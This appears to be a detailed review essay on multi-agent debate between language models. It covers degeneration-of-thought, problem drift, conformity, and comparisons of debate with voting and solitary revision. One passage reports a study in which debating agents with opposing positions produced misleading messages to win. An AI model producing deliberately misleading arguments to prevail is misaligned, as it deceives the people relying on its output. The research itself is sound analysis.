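# Degeneration-of-thought and problem drift: group-level failures in debates between language models

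## How debates between language models work, and what a group-level bias is

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting it one word fragment at a time) answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Researchers call each copy an agent and give it its own prompt. In each round, every agent takes one turn to speak. The idea dates from 2023, and its first proponents hoped that agents would correct one another's mistakes. Research on it grew quickly. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, including 14 from 2023 and 70 from 2025, although its search stopped in July 2025.

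Discussion can also do harm. In group degeneration-of-thought, a debate fails to produce new thoughts and so settles on an error. Problem drift occurs when a debate's answers get worse over the rounds as the agents diverge from the original task. The two can look like opposites, since one involves too little change and the other harmful change. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), who named problem drift, point out that a lack of progress cannot directly cause it, because a score falls only if the answer changes.

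In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) defined degeneration-of-thought, the older of the two terms, as a failure of a single model reviewing its own work, and they proposed debate as the solution. Later writers applied the term to groups. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) writes that researchers have explored the biases of individual models extensively and group-level biases much less, and lists degeneration-of-thought and problem drift as the two exceptions. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a group-level bias, which in turn depends on what happens inside a debate.

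### One debate from start to finish

In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) asked three agents to calculate 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26. Working separately, the agents answered 236, −214 and 210. Each then received the other two agents' responses and an instruction to update its own. In the second round, all three gave the correct answer, 160.

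No agent had started with 160, so none can have copied it from another. Du and colleagues use such cases to argue that debate does more than spread a right answer that one agent already had. But they chose this example as an illustration, and another of their transcripts is less clear. In a word problem about a treasure chest, one agent began with 225 gems and the other with the correct 595. The first agent moved to 560 by mixing parts of the two calculations, then to 595 in the third round, saying it agreed with the other agent. It is unclear from this remark whether the agent had checked the sum or merely given in.

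Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, write the procedure as a formula:

$$y_{i,t} = \pi_i(x;\; Y_{i,t-1},\; y_{i,t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{i,t}$ is the answer of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the set of answers that the agent's peers gave in the previous round. $\pi_i$ is the language model, whose output is partly random, so the same input can produce different answers. In the first round, the agent's only input is $x$.

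A debate's protocol is the set of rules that determine what each agent sees, what the agents should aim for and how the final answer is reached. Motger and colleagues counted 151 distinct designs in the 141 studies they reviewed. In 72.2% of these designs, every agent sees every other agent's messages, and 86.1% pass messages on word for word. Agents speak simultaneously in 47.0% and one after another in 42.4%. When agents speak in turn, an early answer can make later ones more like it, yet few studies control the order. Most designs (81.5%) run all agents on the same underlying model, so any disagreement must come from chance or from differences in the prompts.

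### The two founding designs, and how a debate ends

In a paper first circulated in May 2023, Du and colleagues had agents work towards a common answer rather than defend assigned sides. Usually three agents debated for two rounds, and they almost always agreed by the end. If they didn't, the most common answer was used. Du and colleagues found the agents "agreeable" and suspected that training on human feedback had made them so. Agents took longer to converge when the prompt presented the other agents' answers as "additional advice" than when it told them to base their update on those answers.

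Liang and colleagues set up a contest instead. One debater takes the affirmative side, and the other is told in its prompt that it disagrees. After each round, a third agent acting as judge decides whether the debaters have reached the correct solution, and stops the debate if they have. If the rounds run out first, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript. This design requires disagreement, whereas in Du and colleagues' design it arises only if the agents happen to answer differently.

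The other common way to end a debate is a consensus rule, under which the agents work on one shared solution until enough of them accept it. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, compared three thresholds: more than 50% of the agents, more than 66%, and all of them. With three agents, the first two thresholds, taken literally, both require two agents. In a vote, several solutions stay open until the agents choose among them. Kaesberg and colleagues tried four kinds: one vote each, a ranking of all solutions, a budget of up to 25 points to divide among them, and approval voting, where an agent may back as many solutions as it likes. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases, because agents often approved everything.

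Papers do not use terms such as "consensus" and "majority voting" consistently, and Tillmann complains that it is sometimes unclear whether two papers mean the same thing by them. The count by Motger and colleagues is therefore rough. It found that a judge decides in 39.1% of the 151 designs. Among the 97 designs with an explicit rule for settling the answer, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% require consensus.

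### The same models without a debate

To find out what discussion improves or worsens, an experimenter needs to know what the models do without it. Experimenters usually use one of two procedures for this comparison.

Self-reflection is repeated over rounds, like debate, but involves only one model. The model answers, writes feedback on its answer, uses that feedback to produce a new answer, and repeats the process. Its weakness, as Liang and colleagues note, is that it relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself, so the model that made a mistake is also the one looking for it. Motger and colleagues exclude self-reflection from their definition of debate, so degeneration-of-thought, as Liang and colleagues first defined it, falls outside that definition.

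In these comparisons, majority vote means that a model answers the same question many times independently, with no discussion between the answers, and the most common answer wins. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang et al., 2022) introduced the method as self-consistency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical result, in which Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% correct with one chain of reasoning to 74.4% with a vote over 40 chains on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

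The arithmetic behind the gain is simple. Suppose that each answer is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. At least two of three are then right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784,$$

and the figure approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. A model that is right only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers scatter, so that no single one of them is as common as the right one. But if the wrong answers cluster, voting makes matters worse. On a yes-or-no question, three answers that are each right with probability 0.3 yield a correct majority only 21.6% of the time.

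Independent answers are useful only if they can differ, which depends partly on the sampling temperature. A language model gives every possible next word fragment a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, turns them into probabilities and draws one fragment at random. If the top fragment scores one point higher than the next, it is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring fragment, so copies with the same prompt give practically the same answer and voting is pointless. Liang and colleagues ran their debates at temperature 0 and relied on opposing prompts to make the debaters' answers differ. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) varies the temperature to add noise to a whole group.

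### Three levels of bias

A bias here is an error that consistently leans the same way. Some biases can occur in a single model. For example, developers often use a language model to judge which of two texts is better, and the judge may prefer the longer text regardless of its quality. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) tests for this by replacing one of the two texts with a padded version and checking whether the verdict changes. In the one case it prints, a judge and a critic who debated the verdict showed no preference for the padded text, though a single case cannot establish how common the preference is. Okawa classes the preference for length as an "interaction-level" bias, alongside deference to other speakers, but the two differ in a way that matters for debates, because a preference for length can appear with no second agent present.

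Deference to a peer can't be measured in an agent working alone. Choi and colleagues measure it in cases where an agent and its peer have just given different answers. Conformity is the share of those cases in which the agent next gives the peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. For one model, Qwen-32B, conformity exceeded obstinacy by 0.608 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The gap shrank to 0.024 when Choi and colleagues removed the labels that told the agent which answer was its own and which was the peer's, so most of the deference was a response to the label and not to the content of the answer. Deference doesn't necessarily hurt the group, because the peer may be right. Conformity lowers accuracy only when it changes more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

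This kind of harm appears in the group's output. Borah and Mihalcea (2024), in *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions*, had agents assign tasks to people and looked for gender stereotypes in the assignments. Stereotyping increased after the agents interacted. A single agent often showed an acceptable understanding of such bias when asked to describe it, but agents working together often made biased assignments.

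### Human groups, and a test for models

Psychologists have long studied groups that make worse decisions than their members might have made. In 1972 Irving Janis described groupthink, in which a close-knit group wants unanimity so much that its members stop weighing the alternatives. He drew the idea from American foreign-policy decisions, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Most of his cases were known failures, which makes them weak evidence of how often such groups go wrong, and later laboratory tests gave mixed support. A second line of research concerns information that only some members hold. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student office, and gave each student only part of the facts. The pooled facts favoured one candidate, but the groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew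 and often chose another. In a standard debate between language models, every agent has the same question and the same facts, so this failure can arise only if an experimenter gives different facts to different agents.

One advantage of studying models rather than students is that an experimenter can run the same agents twice, once with discussion and once without. Comparing the two runs shows whether a failure is group-level, meaning that it is absent or smaller when the same models work without talking. If all three agents start with the same misconception and still hold it at the end, the debate has failed to help, but the error is not group-level because each agent already had it before the discussion.

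The fair comparison for a debate that ends in a vote is a majority vote among the same number of independent copies of the model. Voting alone is enough to strengthen a leaning that most voters share. If a model prefers the longer of two texts 60% of the time, a majority vote among three copies that never communicate will favor the longer text 64.8% of the time, and a vote among eleven copies will favor it about 75% of the time. Comparing the debate with a single model would wrongly attribute this increase to the discussion.

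Comparing the agents' answers before and after they talk, as Borah and Mihalcea did, avoids that problem if each agent's answers are scored separately. But a second attempt at the task can also change an agent's answer, even when no peer has spoken. A self-reflection baseline with the same number of rounds controls for this. Du and colleagues included both a majority vote and a self-reflecting model among their baselines in the founding experiments, and debate scored higher than either on their reasoning tasks.

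## Degeneration-of-thought: the 2023 experiment and the term's later use for groups

Du and colleagues used self-reflection only as a baseline, while Liang and colleagues, who were testing debate at the same time, made the weakness of self-reflection their main subject. By their definition, degeneration-of-thought occurs when a model "has established confidence in its answers" and can no longer produce new thoughts by reflecting, even if its first answer was wrong. A model that keeps repeating a correct answer also fits this definition, but the repetition is harmful only when the answer is wrong.

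Liang and colleagues suggest three causes of degeneration-of-thought: biases from the training data may distort the model's view of its own work, the model may be rigid and resist changing its position, and it gets no outside feedback because it works alone. They took this list from writing on human reflection, including a philosophy article on whether reflection leads to wise choices, rather than from tests on models. Rigidity hardly explains the behaviour, since it is nearly another name for it. The lack of outside feedback is easier to test, because an experimenter can supply feedback and see whether the model changes its answer.

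*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes a model's weakness as its own critic to its parameters, the numbers learned in training, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the critique. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for debate as a remedy, since in most debates every agent runs on the same model and so shares the same parameters. If shared parameters are the main cause, a copy with a different prompt should have most of the same blind spots, and much of the help it gives must come from the prompt.

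### Five rounds of reflection, and a rolling circle

To demonstrate the problem, Liang and colleagues forced agents to debate or reflect for five rounds before settling on an answer. They compared neighbouring rounds by hand, scored each pair 1 for disagreement or 0 for agreement, and averaged the scores over many runs. The score measured disagreement between the two debaters in a debate, and between the model's new answer and its previous one in self-reflection. Disagreement was low in self-reflection, and Liang and colleagues concluded that the model was sticking to its wrong first answers.

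The main example is a geometry puzzle. Circle A has a third of the radius of circle B and rolls around the outside of B, without slipping, until it returns to its starting point. How many times does A turn? The model divided B's circumference, $6\pi r$, by A's, $2\pi r$, and answered 3. When it reflected, it wrote that it understood the problem, had used the correct formula for a circumference, had calculated correctly and was confident that the answer was 3. The formula and the division were correct, but the model never examined its mistaken assumption that dividing the circumferences gives the number of turns.

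Dividing them would be right if A rolled along a straight line as long as B's circumference. A would then turn three times. But the path around B bends through a full circle, which adds a turn. The extra turn is easiest to see if A slides around B instead of rolling, with the same point of A always touching B. By the time A is back at the start, it has turned once without rolling at all. The calculation gives the same result. A's centre is always $3r + r = 4r$ from B's centre, and a circle that rolls without slipping turns once for every $2\pi r$ its centre travels:

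$$\frac{2\pi(3r + r)}{2\pi r} = 4$$

People make the same mistake. When this puzzle appeared in 1982 on the SAT, the American college admission test, the examiners believed the answer was 3.

In the debate, the negative debater objected that A turns three times around its own centre and once around B, which makes 4, and the judge agreed. Another transcript shows in more detail how such a correction can happen. Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the question asks for her average speed. The affirmative debater averaged the two speeds and got 2. The negative debater replied, also wrongly, that nobody could work out the answer without knowing the distance. The affirmative debater then pointed out that the way up is as long as the way down, so the negative debater called the distance each way $d$ and divided $2d$ by the total time, $d + d/3$, to get the correct 1.5.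 The mistaken objection had led the debaters to consider the distances, which neither had used before.

Liang and colleagues collected 200 questions for which an appealing first answer is usually wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 26.0% correctly on its own, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, answered 51.0% correctly without debate.

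Self-reflection gained 3 correct answers over the model alone, and debate gained 22. Debate beat the majority vote by 15 questions, or 7.5 percentage points. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points, so chance could account for it. The vote may also have been a weak baseline, because Liang and colleagues give temperature 0 as the setting for their experiments, and repeated answers vary little at that setting. Either they sampled the votes at a higher temperature or the vote's 29.5% understates what voting can achieve.

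Debate also scored higher than self-reflection on more ordinary problems. The scores were 73.8% against 70.8% on a set of grade-school mathematics questions, 65.2% against 58.0% on questions about dates, and 58.8% against 58.0% on questions about coloured objects. However, debate generated more text. On the trick questions, it produced 2.46 times as much as a single worked answer, while self-reflection produced 1.83 times as much.

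### How much of the disagreement came from the prompt

Liang and colleagues also tested translation from Chinese, using sentences whose literal translation makes no sense. One sentence describes the destruction of an enemy division with a verb that usually means "eat up". GPT-3.5-Turbo translated it literally and did so again after reflecting, while the debate arrived at "eliminate". To measure how much the translations varied, Liang and colleagues used

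$$\text{diversity} = 100 - \text{Self-BLEU}(c_1, c_2)$$

where Self-BLEU is a score for how many word sequences two texts have in common. In self-reflection, $c_1$ is the model's first translation and $c_2$ its current one. In debate, $c_1$ is the affirmative debater's translation and $c_2$ the negative debater's. Diversity was 19.3 under self-reflection and 49.7 under debate.

The two procedures behind these figures also used different instructions. The negative debater was told to disagree, whereas the self-reflecting model only had to refine its translation until it found the result satisfactory. A model that followed both instructions would produce more varied translations in the debate, even if it was no better at finding new ideas there. The same problem affects the five-round comparison, because the disagreement score counts how often the debaters opposed each other.

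In Liang and colleagues' data, disagreement closely followed the prompt. They tried four versions of the prompt, ranging from one that demanded full consensus on every point to one that demanded disagreement on every point. The disagreement score reached 0.988 out of 1 under the latter.

Another weakness of the diversity score is that it includes both correct and incorrect first translations. Human judges found that 29.0% of the translations under self-reflection went against common sense. The model had little reason to change many of the others, so their low diversity isn't a sign of degeneration. With debate, diversity more than doubled, but common-sense errors fell by only about a seventh, to 24.8% of translations, so most of the added variety didn't correct anything.

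The experiment lacks a baseline in which a single model is told to argue against its own previous answer. This baseline would separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of being told to disagree. Without it, the experiment supports the claim that self-reflection changed little and corrected little, but not that correcting a stuck model requires a second agent.

The judge's preference for the negative debater may also have contributed to debate's success. With GPT-3.5-Turbo in all three roles, the judge chose the negative debater's answer 104 times and the affirmative debater's 87 times, with 9 ties. With GPT-4 the split was 124 to 67. Liang and colleagues believe that this preference helped, since the affirmative debater tends to make the mistakes that the negative debater has to correct. When the first answer is usually wrong, favouring the debater who opposes it is a good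 policy regardless of the quality of the arguments. But this preference can't fully explain the success, because debate also did better on the grade-school problems, where a single worked answer was right 70.2% of the time.

Later work supports the claim about single models more strongly than it supports debate as the remedy. In *The Mirror Loop* (2025), models that repeatedly evaluated their own output without outside input mostly rephrased earlier conclusions, and a single step that brought in outside information produced a temporary recovery. But *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reverses the 2023 ranking of the two methods for three small models, which gained more from correcting themselves in isolation than from debating, relative to the computation used.

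### Signs of trouble in the debates

The 2023 paper also reports that translations got worse with more debaters. Professional translators rated the translations 3.69 out of 5 on average with two debaters, 3.58 with three and 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues read about a tenth of the test debates to find out why. The transcripts had become long, the debaters tended to forget one another's views, and the judge had more trouble extracting an answer. The researchers blamed the models' limited ability to handle long texts, an ability that has improved a good deal in newer models.

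Longer debates did not produce better translations. Normally the judge decided when to stop, and in most cases one round was enough. When Liang and colleagues made every debate run for a fixed number of rounds, an automatic quality score was highest after the first round and lower after that. Even the first-round score was below that of debates the judge was free to stop. Because the same sentences went through every round, the decline after the first round can't be explained by difficult sentences, which take more rounds and also get worse translations. Translations still scored better under prolonged debate than under prolonged self-reflection, but their decline resembles what Becker and colleagues later called problem drift.

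Requiring debaters to disagree on every point also did worse than the best prompt, a milder one that told them they need not fully agree and that the aim was to find the correct answer. Liang and colleagues suspected that constant opposition turns a debate into a contest. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* supports this explanation with experiments where debaters with opposing positions produced misleading messages to win. Agents that sought consensus, however, dropped useful disagreements too early.

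In the 2023 results, adding agents, rounds or disagreement was not a reliable remedy, even in the experiments that introduced debate as a cure. None of these results shows a group that has run out of new thoughts. Forgetful debaters and debaters that contradict everything can still produce plenty of new text.

### A later test: Multi-Agent Reflexion

Ozer, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAR*, tested the original claim under conditions that should have made it easier for a single model to change its mind. They began with Reflexion, a 2023 method in which a model attempts a task and learns only whether it succeeded. If it fails, it writes a note on what went wrong, keeps the note in memory and tries again. The model therefore gets some outside feedback and has no reason to be confident in an answer that has just failed.

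In programming tasks, Ozer and colleagues still found the same faulty loops and off-by-one errors in one attempt after another. In its notes, the model often restated or defended the mistaken reasoning. This is stronger evidence for degeneration-of-thought than the 2023 comparison, because it involves no instruction to disagree. However, it rests on a reading of the logs, and Ozer and colleagues do not report how often the model repeated itself. One of their examples shows a different failure, in which the model replaced its old idea with a worse one. A function was supposed to add up the squares of the odd numbers in a list. After a failed attempt, the model decided that the task was to "double the difference" of the elements and rewrote the program to do that.

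Multi-Agent Reflexion replaces the single note-writer with a group. After a failure, several critics with different prompts, such as a skeptic and a logician, each write a diagnosis. They debate for up to two rounds, and a judge turns the discussion into one note for the next attempt. Every role uses GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Test | Model alone | Reflexion | Multi-Agent Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 hard questions that require combining several documents) | 32.0% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
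| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 67.1% | 76.4% | 82.6% |

The gain over Reflexion on HotPotQA is three questions out of 100, too few to mean much. Ozer and colleagues blame the scoring, which requires an exact match with the reference answer. In one case the system answered "women's interest magazines" five times and was marked wrong each time because the reference answer also contained the word "fortnightly". Counting only unchanged answers would make this group look stuck, although its answer was right from the start.

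On HumanEval the gain is larger, but the comparison may be uneven. Ozer and colleagues describe Reflexion as having two attempts at each programming task, and their own system as having up to three. If those limits applied to the runs in the table, some of the 6.2 points may come from the extra attempt. The group method also needed 300 to 400 model calls per task, about three times as many as Reflexion. Ozer and colleagues did not test Reflexion with the same number of calls, or test critics that wrote their diagnoses without debating. Their results therefore suggest that several critics are better than one, but leave open whether the critics need to debate.

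The group could also get stuck. In one HotPotQA run, it named the right brewery, "Stone Brewing Co", but failed because the reference answer was "Stone Brewing". By the fifth attempt, after several rounds of critique of a correct answer, the system was repeating almost the same search until it reached its limit of six actions.

### From one model to a group

Ozer and colleagues use the term as Liang and colleagues defined it, and so do others. Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, write that debate counters the "single-agent" degeneration of thought. Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, describe a single agent that can't produce new thoughts once it is confident. Both papers also discuss failures of debate, but under other names. Van Mulders and colleagues mention "silent agreement", in which agents give in to the majority's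 answer, and Khatri and colleagues mention premature consensus.

Liang and colleagues reported low disagreement in a model reflecting alone, while their debaters disagreed a great deal, as the prompts required. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, cites them as evidence that groups of agents end up "degenerating into premature convergence in debate", which is nearly the opposite of what they found.

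Tillmann's review uses the term in both ways, defining degeneration-of-thought as a failure of reflection and also listing it among the group-level biases. It says that Liang and colleagues looked for the best moment to end a debate in order to mitigate degeneration-of-thought, which suggests how the meaning may have shifted. In the 2023 paper, the debate itself mitigates the problem, and stopping early is meant to protect the quality of the answer. Describing early stopping as the remedy implies that the problem arises in the debate. A handful of papers can't show which meaning is more common, but the older one was still in use in August 2026.

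The two failures would have different causes and call for different remedies. Liang and colleagues attribute the single model's failure to its confidence and the lack of outside input. A group might get stuck because its members respond to one another's answers and, once they agree, have nothing left to debate. Adding an agent is a sensible response to the first problem but could make the second worse.

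### What a group version would have to show

To establish degeneration-of-thought in groups, an experimenter would have to show that agents in a debate stop producing new answers or arguments while they are wrong, and that they do so more than the same agents would alone. An answer or argument counts as new only if no agent in the group has already given it, so an agent that switches to a peer's answer has not produced a new one.

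The nearest thing to such a test comes from Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They ran groups of three identical agents on three small models. In one condition, the agents read one another's answers in every round. In the other, each agent received the same messages with its peers' answers removed, and revised its own answer the same number of times. No prompt assigned an agent to the opposing side. Over twelve turns on 600 questions, Batra and colleagues counted the groups in which no agent changed its answer after the first turn:

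| Model | Debate | Same agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 67% |

In all three models, the agents stopped changing their answers sooner when they debated, the reverse of what Liang and colleagues found. The instruction to disagree may not be the only reason, since the studies differ in models, questions and temperature. But one would expect this reversal if much of the disagreement in 2023 came from the prompt.

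These percentages include groups that had settled on the right answer, for which stopping is not a failure. A separate result comes from three-round debates in which most of the agents in a group started with the wrong answer. All three agents ended up agreeing on that answer 76% of the time in both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication. Groups that started out wrong were therefore more likely to unite behind their error when they communicated, which satisfies most of the definition as far as answers go, at least for models of this size. But part of the increase must come from agents who gave up a different answer, possibly the right one. Those groups lost an alternative they already had, which is a different failure from being unable to think of one.

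Whether debating agents also run out of arguments is less clear. In Batra and colleagues' longer debates, responses grew between the second and the last turns even though the answers did not change. Qwen's responses gained 224 characters on average, while those of the same agents working alone shrank by 69. Length does not show whether the additional text contained a new argument. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured novelty more directly. Three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim, then read one another's arguments and responded. Ji converted the arguments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculated how far each second-round argument was from everything in the first round. The median distance was 0.068, so a typical response was very close to something an agent had already argued.

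This could mean that the group had stopped producing new thoughts, or that it had nothing more to find, since all three agents had the same evidence and discussion could not add to it. Ji's measurements also include agents that were right. The study did not test a single agent running on the same model, so there is no way to tell whether one would have repeated itself as much alone. Studies of joint idea generation have a related problem. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), the ideas of ordinary debating groups became more similar over the rounds, but an open-ended creative task has no single correct answer for the group to miss. Repetition also occurs in debates that drift from their task.

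## Debate compared with voting, solitary revision and a fully informed agent

Voting can raise accuracy without any discussion, so the gain from a debate that ends in a vote may come entirely from the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by counting votes before the agents had read each other's answers and again after several exchanges. They concluded that the early vote accounts for most of the gain and built a mathematical model to explain why.

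### Why talking can leave the average unchanged

The model reduces an agent to a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it picks its answer at random with those probabilities. In the full version, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, but the overall chance of each answer is still its share of the weight. The agent then reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

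Suppose three identical agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and each starts with weight 2 on the right one and 1 on the wrong one. Each answers correctly with probability 2/3. All three then see the same three answers and make the same update:

| Right answers among the three | Probability | New weights (right : wrong) | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/27 | 2 : 4 | 1/3 |
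| 1 | 6/27 | 3 : 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 12/27 | 4 : 2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 8/27 | 5 : 1 | 5/6 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$\frac{1}{27}\cdot\frac{1}{3}+\frac{6}{27}\cdot\frac{1}{2}+\frac{12}{27}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{8}{27}\cdot\frac{5}{6}=\frac{2}{3},$$

which is where the agents began. The same thing happens with any starting weights. If the total weight is $S$ and the belief in the right answer is $p$, the right answer holds weight $Sp$. Among $N$ agents, $Np$ are expected to answer correctly, so the expected new belief is

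$$\frac{Sp+Np}{S+N}=p.$$

A quantity like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

Beliefs in individual debates can still change while the average stays flat. In the example, one exchange lowers the belief to 1/2 or less in 7 cases out of 27. The group then has no tendency to recover, because its expected belief stays at the new level. Since many debates can get worse this way, a flat average doesn't rule out the problem drift that Becker and colleagues traced over seven rounds.

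Voting helps in this model. If the three agents vote before talking, the majority is right 74.1% (20/27) of the time, compared with 66.7% for each agent alone. If they exchange answers once, answer again and then vote, the majority's accuracy falls slightly, to 72.4%. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all three have updated on the same evidence, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

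The proof applies only when the agents start out alike and all see one another, when each works alone, or when they form separate groups that never communicate and the agents within each group are alike. When agents see only some of their peers, an individual's expected belief can change. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each of which sees only its own answer and those of its two neighbours. The agents start with equal weights on right and wrong answers, and only one of them answers correctly. The agent opposite it sees no correct answer, so its belief in the correct answer falls further than the others' and is then expected to rise again as it sees their later answers.

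The update rule matters more than who sees whom. In the model, an answer adds the same weight whether it is right or wrong and however good the argument behind it. The main hope for debate is that correct arguments are more convincing than incorrect ones. If they were, the right answer would gain more weight per supporter and the average belief would climb. The model assumes this away, so the proof can't show that it doesn't happen in real debates. (The model also gives an agent's own answer the same weight as a peer's, which real agents often don't.)

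### Five agents, with and without the talking

Choi and colleagues gave seven tests to groups of five identical agents, running on one of two small models. The tests ranged from arithmetic to picking the more helpful and less harmful of two texts. These are the average scores when every agent sees every other:

| Model | One agent | Debate, 2 exchanges | Debate, 3 exchanges | Debate, 5 exchanges | Vote, no debate |
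|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

The vote also took much less computation. It used five answers, while a debate with two exchanges used fifteen, and the agents also had to read their peers' answers. With the same amount of computation, the vote could have included at least fifteen answers.

For Qwen, however, the vote's lead comes entirely from two tests. The vote scored 99.0% on randomly generated sums, against 76.0% for debate with two exchanges, and 94.0% on grade-school word problems, against 88.7%. Over the other five tests, debate was ahead by an average of 1.3 points. For Llama, the vote led by 1.4 points on the same five. With 100 to 300 questions per test, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance, so it is fair to conclude that, outside arithmetic, debate added computation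 and made little difference.

Choi and colleagues checked the martingale directly by tracking the average accuracy of the individual agents. It was nearly constant on most tests. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest continuation of a passage, the average for Qwen's agents stayed between 78.7% and 79.0% throughout, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

This series seems to begin after the first exchange, which would leave out the first effect of discussion. Single copies of Qwen averaged 81.4% on the sums, but the debating agents averaged only 54.0% at the first measurement in the series. On the word problems the figures were 87.1% and 77.4%, and on the other five tests they differed by less than 2 percentage points. A fall of 27 points contradicts the model, unless it has little to do with what the agents believed. Choi and colleagues limited each reply to 512 tokens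 and asked for the final answer in a fixed format. A debater that reached the limit or didn't follow the format may have been marked wrong on a sum it had done correctly.

They found elsewhere that the way answers are formatted and read can reverse the result. When they used Du and colleagues' method to read the answers to the word problems, debate beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they used their own format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. Some of debate's reputation may therefore come from earlier experiments in which the grading program misread more answers before the debate than after it.

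Stronger models gave similar results. With a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the vote scored 94.3% on the word problems and debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, the vote and a debate with one exchange differed by at most one percentage point on each of four tests. Debate did slightly better on medical questions when the agents had different personas, such as doctor and psychologist. It scored 84.2% and the vote 82.4%, a difference of 5 questions out of 272.

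If debate fails because right and wrong answers spread equally well, a rule that favours right answers should help. Choi and colleagues first tested this by using the answer key to prevent any agent that gave the correct answer from changing it. After five exchanges, Qwen's average rose from about 71% to 82.9%. The correct answers aren't known in practice, so they then used the majority's answer instead. In one version, an agent that agreed with the majority kept its answer, and in the other, each agent had a 30% chance of switching to the majority's answer. The averages rose to 75.2% and 75.8%, still below the 76.9% the agents would have scored by voting at the start.

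### Revising with and without peers

An agent that revises alone is a group of one, so by the same theorem its average accuracy shouldn't change. But in *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna report agents that improved a great deal by revising alone. They tested teams of ten identical agents on GSM-Hard and MMLU-Hard. GSM-Hard consists of grade-school word problems with large and unusual numbers substituted in, and MMLU-Hard consists of multiple-choice questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

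In every condition, the agents answered independently, revised twice and then voted. Only the material they had for the revision differed. Debating agents saw the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine peers, while solitary agents saw only their own previous answer. Other teams saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt does harm whatever it contains. The scores were:

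| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Solitary revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
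| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Solitary revision beat debate in all six comparisons, and debate processed 2.2 to 3.4 times as much text. Both of Llama's gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Each figure comes from three runs over the same 100 questions, except the one for Qwen on GSM-Hard, where the model answered 1,017 problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna's significance tests treat the three runs as 300 separate questions, which makes the smaller gaps look more reliable than they are.

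On GSM-Hard, revising helped more than voting did. At least one of Qwen's ten first answers was correct on only 39.7% of problems, so no vote over them could have scored higher. After solitary revision, the vote scored 61.0%. The first prompt had asked for at most four lines of reasoning, which may have left more room for improvement than usual. Still, the result limits what *Debate or Vote* can establish. Voting accounts for most of the improvement when a model's first attempt is about as good as its second.

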